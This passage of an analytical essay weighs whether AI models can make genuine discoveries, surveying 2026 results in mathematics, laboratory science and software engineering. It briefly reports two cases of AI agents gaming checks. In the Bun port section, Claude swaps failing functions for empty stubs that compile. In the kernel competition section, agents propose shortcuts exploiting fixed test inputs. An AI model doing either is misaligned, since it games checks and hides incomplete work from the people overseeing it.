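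The two views disagree about whether models will come up with new concepts. It is harder to say whether they disagree about choosing research questions. Researchers say in their papers which questions they found interesting, and often why, so on either view a model can learn to ask similar ones. Only the generalization view gives reason to expect questions that redirect a field. This prediction is very hard to test, because it may take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking.

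### Sutton's argument about imitation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that models trained by imitation produce output that is novel or good, but not both. His premise is that discovery needs variation (generating candidates), evaluation (telling the good ones from the bad) and selective retention (using the good ones as the starting point for the next round).

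The conclusion requires a further premise, that imitation doesn't select for good new ideas. Pre-training supplies variation, because a model that samples its next word at random can write sentences nobody has written. But pre-training rewards only resemblance to existing text. Output close to that text is likely to be good, because people already chose what to write and publish, but it isn't new. When a model departs from the text, its output is new, but nothing in the training favors good departures over bad ones.

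Sutton exempts systems that add search or reinforcement learning, which supply the missing evaluation and retention. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses search. A language model writes programs that attempt a mathematical problem, and the system scores them and builds the next generation from the best. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems over a few months, and it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

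The premise about imitation is the weakest part of the argument. Published text includes reviews, corrections and explanations of why an approach failed, so a model can learn to criticise drafts by imitation. It can then propose an idea, find its flaws and keep the parts that are sound within one long answer, without a reward.

Read literally, the conclusion also conflicts with the results of Pruthi and colleagues, whose step-by-step models learned from worked examples alone and still solved new chains of operations, producing output that was both new and good. Sutton could reply that putting familiar steps in a new order is not discovery. That is reasonable, but it narrows the argument to new concepts and perhaps to links between fields. The argument then no longer gives a reason to expect models to fail on open problems that known methods can solve.

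The exemption probably covers every system behind the main mathematical results of 2026, so those results can't refute Sutton. They are still relevant to the moderate coverage view, which has no such exemption as long as the verifier only selects among the model's ideas.

### Several hundred open problems

A problem listed as open may already have a forgotten solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, explained that he lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know a solution. As with leakage in a vintage corpus, a model can appear to discover a result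 that was already in text available to it. A claim to have solved an open problem therefore needs a literature search as well as a correct proof.

Later claims about Erdős's problems hold up better. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their system had solved nine of them on its own, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The system combines language models with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a success rate, which a count of nine solutions does not. Models solved two of its 68 open problems, or 3%, within a fixed budget.

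In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of another conjecture by Erdős, which limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also mentions the disproof. Bloom, who had exposed the mistake of the previous autumn, co-wrote the paper that verified the proof, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture*, from the news aggregator Improve the News, relays a claim that the model connected algebraic number theory with discrete geometry in a way that specialists had not. If so, the model linked two fields, but Erdős had already used number theory on the problem in 1946, when he counted unit distances in a grid by counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. Part of the link therefore already existed, as the moderate coverage view would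 predict.

The largest set of results appeared on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, nearly all produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. They also include a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, which stunned leading mathematicians, according to The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

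*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts the results and finds that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover roughly 6% of the approximately 4,000 problems that the company had posed. This may understate what the model can do, because OpenAI published only the results that it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. They would be very useful for comparing the two views. The moderate coverage view would gain support if the model failed mostly on problems that experts expect to need new concepts, and would lose some if the failures had no such pattern.

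According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI attributes almost all the results to a single AI agent working from a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. That is too little computing for thousands of agents per problem, though one agent can try and discard many approaches in three hours. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by going through cases, and the others needed a general argument.

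The model may also have chosen some of the manuscripts' questions itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect this, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of certain questions that were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked, according to the same article. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find questions that it is able to answer, which is easier than finding questions whose answers other people will use.

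### Navier–Stokes and an existing method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that some flows do not. About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model and exchanging messages, took 88 hours to prove that when a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

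The decisive idea seems to have come from two human mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a method very different from what most others in the field were doing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* outlines the method. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents appear to have found a cascade that avoids the roughness. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

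By this account, the agents completed a line of work whose central idea had already been published. The moderate coverage view predicts that very impressive solutions by known methods, like this one, are possible. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have had access to the earlier papers. OpenAI's result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is harder to classify. About 100 agents showed in 50 hours that a smooth flow governed by these equations can break down without any outside force, whereas the cascade that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published for the same equations by 2023 needed one.

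People at OpenAI also decided what the agents worked on. They started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which suggested that such problems were within reach. They assigned separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that flows stay smooth. After the Euler result, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The choice of question and much of the selective retention were therefore partly human work.

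### Did the Riemann hypothesis need a new idea?

The best candidate for a new idea is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20 after working with an internal version of Claude. In March 2026, before the proof was released, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are pretty sure it needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the remark. Both views allow for a new connection, but a new type of mathematics would count against the moderate coverage view.

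Alpöge's description fits a connection between ideas, at least at the start. He steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was new. He thinks the argument descends from Stepanov's proof of an analogous statement about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it by chaining together copies of an existing construction called a theta lift. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge expects will astonish other mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also acknowledges that some of Claude's technical advances went beyond his own command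 of the subject.

One could call that chain a bold use of a known construction, or a new concept made of known parts. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leans towards the first reading. She called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). But all modern proofs by people also rest on structures that earlier mathematicians created, so her argument can't settle the question on its own.

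It will take time to settle whether the proof contains new ideas, because nobody fully understands it yet. Mathematicians have to identify the ideas in a proof before they can tell whether those ideas came from earlier work. The same is true of OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that this result simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

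Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The draft has gaps, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, they can compare the two proofs to see whether Claude's contains ideas that a human expert didn't need. It would also show that the problem was within human reach in 2026. Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI together might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

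### What computers and people have checked

A successful Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and that any paper published with it describes the same proof.

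The Riemann proof has passed the most thorough checks. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. The day after its release, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified that the statement and the proof are correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two groups used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument. Datta reports that another team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, which should make the ideas easier to extract. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award its prize.

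The Navier–Stokes result has passed a Lean check too, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is probably true, but anyone who judges the method's novelty from the paper is judging a different argument from the one the computer checked. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced their own stronger solution.

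The October manuscripts are less settled. About 42% of the main results have complete Lean proofs, but on October 10 Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI reworked 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, and the share could rise because experts have yet to read most of the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some of them perhaps serious.

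The manuscripts are slow to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a colleague tried to read the one about a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until they release it, the claim is not evidence for either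 view.

### Research where checking is slow

A computer can often check a candidate mathematical result as soon as a model produces it, at negligible cost. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Discovery claims from outside mathematics in 2026 are correspondingly fewer and more disputed.

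One of the better documented cases comes from chemistry. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one let their AI systems, Gemini 4 Argon and Maria, choose a promising line of research and then tested it in a robotic laboratory. The systems proposed forming bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Chemists often need several separate operations to make such compounds, and the new method carries them out in a single vessel. The systems planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Most of the first reactions failed to give the desired result. Chemists then found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. After 31 days the campaign had produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

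Merging known operations into one is recombination, and a compound can be missing from a catalogue without involving a new idea. The moderate coverage view is therefore consistent with this result. The campaign also shows how much scarcer feedback is in a laboratory. The AI systems got 384 results in a month, and some showed only that the ingredients didn't mix. The systems needed people to work out why.

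Anthropic's claim in biology is more contentious. In 2026 the company opened a molecular biology laboratory where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists run the experiments. On September 23 it announced the laboratory's first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic compared the pattern to the one that led to CRISPR and said nobody had described it before. A biologist replied in a widely shared post that finding a strange gene next to a cluster of repeats is often the easy part. Scientists still have to work out what the enzyme does and then make it do something useful.

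A group in Copenhagen also disputes who made the discovery first. Its members say they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026). If those findings reached the agents, through training or otherwise, the agents' success would be little evidence for or against either view. If they didn't, the agents repeated in 21 hours part of what specialists had found over years. That would be a real achievement, though probably one that came from searching known sequences with known techniques. Anthropic could help settle whether the findings reached the agents by publishing a record of what they read.

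In a case from history, a model linked scattered sources, and one person could check the link. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned album of drawings from 1808. In 22 minutes the model proposed a French aristocrat, the viscount de Chabot, based partly on a footnote in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries ordered the archival documents and found a diary entry in which de Chabot describes drawing a fort that appears in the album. No single source contained the answer, but the pieces were spread across several, so this case also fits the moderate view.

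On November 25 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed something much more ambitious in a preprint, a theory of quantum gravity in empty space that is meant to give finite answers where other calculations give infinite ones. He worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI paid for the computing. The 83-page paper recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of black holes, including a correction to it. A theory of this kind must reproduce these results, but Chandrasekaran knew them in advance, so matching them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems introduced by the AI, and that Peter Woit, a mathematician known for his criticism of theoretical physics, called the paper a "publicity stunt". If the theory is right,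 it could be a new concept of the kind the moderate view rules out. Physicists may need years to find out whether it is right, and they would still have to establish how much of the idea came from the model.

AI research falls in between, since a computer can run the experiments but people have to decide whether the results are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

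Two cases are a small sample, and an author may judge a rival answer to his own question harshly, but the cases still show which parts of the research the agents could do. According to IO+, 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors in an earlier independent evaluation of the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues could do the coding, but they fell short where no test program could measure how well they were doing.

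### Covered ideas or cheap checks?

Two explanations could fit this pattern of results. Models may be limited to ideas covered by their training data, in which case they should recombine known ideas well in any field, even where checking is slow, but fail at new concepts even in mathematics. Or they may be limited to work that is easy to check. They should then eventually find new concepts in mathematics, but do badly at laboratory research even when it only requires recombining known ideas.

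| | Cheap check | Slow or costly check |
|---|---|---|
| Known ideas recombined | Navier–Stokes: solved | Chemistry campaign: worked after chemists' corrections. Two AI research papers: both rejected |
| Possibly a new idea | Riemann hypothesis: solved, novelty of the idea undecided | Quantum gravity: correctness undecided |

The rejected papers suggest that the work of verifying results is a separate obstacle, at least if the original research questions required only recombination. The Riemann proof is the most important case for judging whether models can go beyond recombination. If mathematicians conclude that it contains a concept that recombining known ideas could not produce, the moderate coverage view is wrong about where the boundary lies in mathematics. If they find only a surprising connection, both explanations remain possible.

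Comparing mathematics with laboratory science can't separate the two explanations, because the fields differ both in coverage and in how easily results can be checked. A mathematical result is itself a written proof, whereas laboratory scientists leave much of what they know unwritten, including which ingredients tend to spoil a reaction. If an AI system overlooks an incompatible starting material, the cause may be sparse training data, slow feedback, or both.

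A better test would vary how hard results are to check within one field. OpenAI's October manuscripts allow a rough version of this test, because more than half of the main results came without a complete Lean proof. If experts eventually find few serious errors in those results, the model produces good mathematics without a formal check on each answer. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have failed to formalize some proofs that were wrong, which would give the unformalized group a higher error rate.

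A laboratory could run a cleaner experiment using its unpublished results. Specialists would first sort the open questions behind those results into ones that recombining known ideas should answer and ones that seem to need a new concept. Half of the AI agents could then request any experiment the laboratory had already done and get the outcome within seconds, while the other half would have to answer without feedback. If fast outcomes raised the success rate on both kinds of question, the difficulty of checking ideas would have been the main obstacle. If they helped only with recombination, thin coverage would remain the better explanation for the failures on new concepts.

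The specialists' sorting would be the weak point, because they could misjudge which questions need a new concept. Experts have already misjudged by decades how soon the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. The laboratory would also have no results for experiments that its scientists never thought of, which are the ones an agent with a new idea is most likely to request.

Some observers suspect that OpenAI's manuscripts are a by-product of reinforcement learning on mathematics, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. An agent without similar training on laboratory outcomes might make poor use of even fast feedback during the experiment, so a full test would have to include a model that had practised on older results from the same laboratory.

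## Engineering problems without precedent

Programmers usually find out within minutes whether their code compiles, runs and passes its tests. Unlike laboratory research, software therefore provides quick feedback, even on projects that nobody has attempted. If AI agents fail at such a project, slow feedback is unlikely to be the reason.

### Four ways to be new

An engineering project can be new in its size, its medium (the language, chip or tool the engineers work with), its combination of requirements or its design principle. A payroll program for a country that has just rewritten its tax law has to meet a combination of rules that no earlier program met, but its size, language and design are ordinary. The first version of Bitcoin was a fairly small program in C++, a very common language, and relied largely on published cryptographic techniques. Its design principle was new, because nobody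 had previously found a workable way for strangers to keep a shared ledger without a trusted operator.

The two views make different predictions for each kind of newness:

| What is new | Strict coverage view | Moderate coverage view | Generalization view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Failure, unless people split the job into covered pieces | Success if the data covers the pieces and the way to divide the job | Success, as long as errors don't accumulate |
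| Medium | Failure | Success where the new medium has familiar equivalents | Success after reading the manual and experimenting |
| Combination of requirements | Failure | Success, unless the requirements interact in unfamiliar ways | Success, though interactions make it harder |
| Design principle | Failure | Failure, often a copy of the nearest known design | Some success once the model has the project's context |

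The row on the medium depends on whether a manual in the prompt counts as coverage. Here it does not, because coverage refers only to training data. If it did, the coverage view would become a claim about the information available to a model, and most of the disagreement would disappear. The moderate view still allows a model to use a manual by matching new commands to familiar ones, but it predicts trouble with commands that have no familiar counterpart.

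### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026, much of the time using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner supervised the agents alone and thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

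Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a good result. But some outside evidence supports his claim that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already runs on the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that had not officially come out.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files, then ran about 50 workflows. Most were loops in which one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for bugs in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. At list prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

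The old program had 1,448 files, averaging about 370 lines each, so a single agent's task was a fairly short translation. If agents had an independent 99% chance of success on each file, they would get all of them right only about once in two million attempts. But they didn't have to get everything right the first time, because they could use Bun's tests to find errors and repair them one at a time. The tests make more than a million checks, and they are written in TypeScript and work whatever language Bun itself is written in. The new code passed the whole suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, and he reports that the agents skipped or deleted no tests.

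The port was therefore new mainly in its size. The old program specified the behaviour, was already divided into files and came with tests. Sumner even asked for code that looked like a mechanical translation. Howard described Claude's C compiler as translation between parts of the training data, but that description fits the Bun port better. Both the moderate coverage view and the generalization view predict that the port would succeed.

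One part of the job had no counterpart in the old program. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 separate units, called crates, so that the Rust code would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates. Sumner calls these the trickiest class of error, and removing them exposed about 16,000 more compiler errors. The agents worked out where the code should go and fixed the errors. This shows that they could reorganize a large program, but programmers have written a lot about dividing Rust projects, and the compiler reports every circular dependency.

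Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from the released version of a program. One such expression also updated a table that Bun needs to refresh web pages during development, so refreshing sometimes failed, but only in the released version. A learner that relies on swaps would make this kind of mistake, because the two commands behave the same in every test version of the program. But people make it too, and Sumner had asked for a close translation, so the regressions are only weak evidence for the coverage view.

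### Without an old program to copy

If Sumner had instead asked for a program that manages memory in a way no existing program does, the agents would have had no files to translate, no division to start from and no tests of the new behaviour. They could have written their own tests, but any misunderstanding in their design would probably have carried over into those tests.

During the port, Sumner told Claude to get every crate to compile, and Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones that compiled but didn't do the work. Sumner noticed, and told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them. The Zig original showed what each function was supposed to do, but in a project with a new design, someone has to know this without looking it up.

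The Bun port therefore provides very little evidence about design principles. It does show that agents can handle a very large project if they can take most of the design from an earlier program.

### Programming languages that few people use

A new medium is easier to study than a new design, because researchers can keep the problem fixed and change only the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to counting primes and finding the longest increasing subsequence. The models had to solve them in five esoteric programming languages, which are designed to be strange. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory and change its contents. A Befunge-98 program runs in different directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs read like plays,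 and Unlambda programs do everything by applying functions to other functions. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labeled Python, 2,028 labeled Brainfuck and 11 labeled Shakespeare.

The prompts included the documentation for each language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any esoteric language, even when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing what the program did. Without revisions, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter in these languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models were held back by their unfamiliarity with the languages, as the coverage view predicts. They acknowledged that proving this would require an invented language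 whose presence in the training data the researchers control.

Three months later, this explanation looked much weaker. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six coding agents in all the languages except Unlambda, whose interpreter (the program that runs its code) was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in one session, kept its files, and could run its code any number of times and submit three answers per problem. Two models, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Kimi K2.5, were tested in both studies.

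| Language | GPT-5.4, five revisions | GPT-5.4, as an agent | Kimi K2.5, five revisions | Kimi K2.5, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them, presumably without any change to its training data. Thin coverage may have made the languages hard for it, but did not limit what it could do. Access to an interpreter doesn't fully explain the improvement. In March, the EsoLang-Bench website listed a Brainfuck score of only 13.8% for Codex with an interpreter. GPT-5.4 also ran in Codex in the later study, so the model or the session rules must have mattered too.

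On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. The agent then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed. In Python it could name memory cells and reuse arithmetic code, whereas in Brainfuck it had to track all of this implicitly. When the researchers banned generators, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

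The moderate coverage view can explain much of this. The agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and hobbyists had published programs that generate Brainfuck long before. But nobody told the agents to do this, so anyone who holds the view has to accept that models can find such workarounds themselves. GPT-5.4 also still solved 36% of the problems when it had to write Brainfuck directly. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the models' training data and don't claim that it lacked these languages.

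Esoteric languages are hard as well as rare, so it helps to compare them with rare languages that are otherwise ordinary. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages with little public code. The models solved 0% to 1% of hard problems in these languages, compared with 27% to 84% in languages such as Lua and Haskell, and 59% to 89% in Python and Java. The models had no manual in this test, so both views predict failure.

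Adding examples or retrieved documentation to the prompt helped the models less than further pre-training on the little public code available, which raised their scores to about 15%. Giagnorio and colleagues got above 25% by also restoring the model's ability to follow instructions. A modest amount of training on unfamiliar material made a clear difference, as it did for the 1930 model that learned to repair software. These results favour the coverage view, but the models could not run their code. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent that consulted the documentation of another new language, Cangjie, and ran its code did better than models that were fine-tuned or given retrieved documentation. Documentation may be most useful to a model that can also test its code.

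Training data can also cover only part of a language. FORM is a language for long algebraic calculations, used mainly in particle physics. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how models did on two sets of FORM tasks without documentation. No model wrote a valid program for any of the 100 tasks in the first set, which depends on expressions peculiar to FORM, but the open model GLM-5.3 solved 47% of the 32 tasks in the second, which resembles ordinary symbolic programming. Compositional coverage predicts this difference, because success depends on whether the parts of a task have familiar equivalents.

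### Chips with little documentation

The same problem matters commercially for new computer chips. Programmers write kernels, short programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication efficiently on a particular chip. Many examples exist for CUDA, the system for programming Nvidia's chips, but few exist for its newer competitors. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, cites a test in which GPT-5.2, given four attempts at each task, wrote correct kernels for 92% of tasks in CUDA and 14% in Ascend C, the language of Huawei's AI chips. He also cites a test on Pallas, another sparsely documented language, in which curated documentation raised the share of correct programs from 5.8% to 37.3%.

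Some developers help models work around the gap. In *AscendCraft* (2026), the model writes in a simpler language and a further step translates the result into Ascend C, much as the strongest agents used Python to produce Brainfuck. In *Beyond Experience*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) give their agents a searchable collection of documentation and existing code, and argue that an agent learning only from its own attempts "rarely tries a mechanism it does not know". If so, experimenting is a poor substitute for coverage when the solution needs an unfamiliar mechanism.

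Chun's own project tested how far agents can get by collecting the knowledge themselves. In September 2026 he entered a competition to speed up three kernels on the RNGD, a recent chip from FuriosaAI. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra spent 12 days on the task. They summarized the manual for the chip's programming language and checked the summary's 716 citations, 33 of which needed fixing. They turned compiler errors and findings from the chip into 141 rules about what the language allows. They also wrote small programs to measure the chip. One of these showed that two processing clusters fetched data only 1.47 times as fast as one, so the agents knew that doubling the clusters wouldn't double the speed.

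The final kernels ran 9.3 times as fast as the official versions on average (geometric mean), and the entry came seventh of 79 teams. The speedup is less impressive than it looks, because some of the official versions were very slow. But each final kernel took at most 1.25 times as long as moving the necessary data alone, so little room for improvement remained. The agents also proposed shortcuts that exploited the competition's fixed test inputs, which Chun at first accepted and later banned.

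The strict coverage view doesn't predict this success. The moderate view is consistent with it, since splitting work between processors and reducing the data they exchange are standard techniques on other chips. The training data probably lacked facts about this chip, which the agents got by reading and measuring. A case study without a comparison group can't show how much each source of knowledge contributed. Chun could find out by repeating the project with agents that have the manual but can't run measurements, and with agents that have the chip but no manual.

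### Karpathy's remark about nanochat

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot from scratch. He said he had written almost all of it by hand. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times but found them "net unhelpful," and he suggested poor coverage as a reason: "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution" (quoted in a discussion on Hacker News).

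Karpathy gave more detail in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, transcribed in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. The agents had helped with a report, which was mostly routine text, and with rewriting the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) in Rust. He didn't know Rust well, but he had tests and a Python version he fully understood. The rewrite was like the Bun port on a smaller scale, and the agents were useful for the same reasons. Nanochat included tasks with and without a reference, and the agents did better on those with one.

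Willison wrote in March 2026 that November 2025 had been an inflection point, when coding agents "got really good", only a month after Karpathy's remark. That same month, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a simplified version of nanochat's training code, runs a short training session and keeps the change if the model improves. So agents had become useful on code very close to the code he had thought too unusual for them. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy later marvelled that a model could reorganize a 100,000-line program. But Karpathy kept the coverage explanation, and said that models excel at tasks like those in their reinforcement learning and struggle outside the data distribution.

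The remark failed within months if it was a forecast that agents would remain of little use on such code. It is harder to judge as an explanation of what happened in October 2025, because Karpathy had only said "possibly" and three things changed at once. The models improved, and the task changed from writing a new program to adjusting an existing one with a numerical score after each attempt. Nanochat had also been public since October 2025, so later models may have learned from it. Researchers could separate these effects by giving 2026 agents a private program in a similarly unusual style and asking them both to write missing parts and to tune existing ones.

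### Can every project be divided into covered parts?

Dividing a large project into parts is useful only if the model can build each part and the parts work together. Without that condition, a defender of the coverage view can explain all these successes by saying that every large project divides into parts that the training data covers, but the claim is almost empty because every program divides into single instructions. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Kimi K2.5 still solved just 5% of the problems as an agent.

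The reply does make predictions if the training data must also cover how to divide the project into parts. It then predicts failure when nobody has written down how to divide this kind of project, even if every part would be easy once identified. It also predicts failure when familiar parts interact in a way the data doesn't show, as in the tasks of Chang and colleagues where one input affects the answer by two routes. Engineers then can't give each part to a separate team and simply combine the answers.

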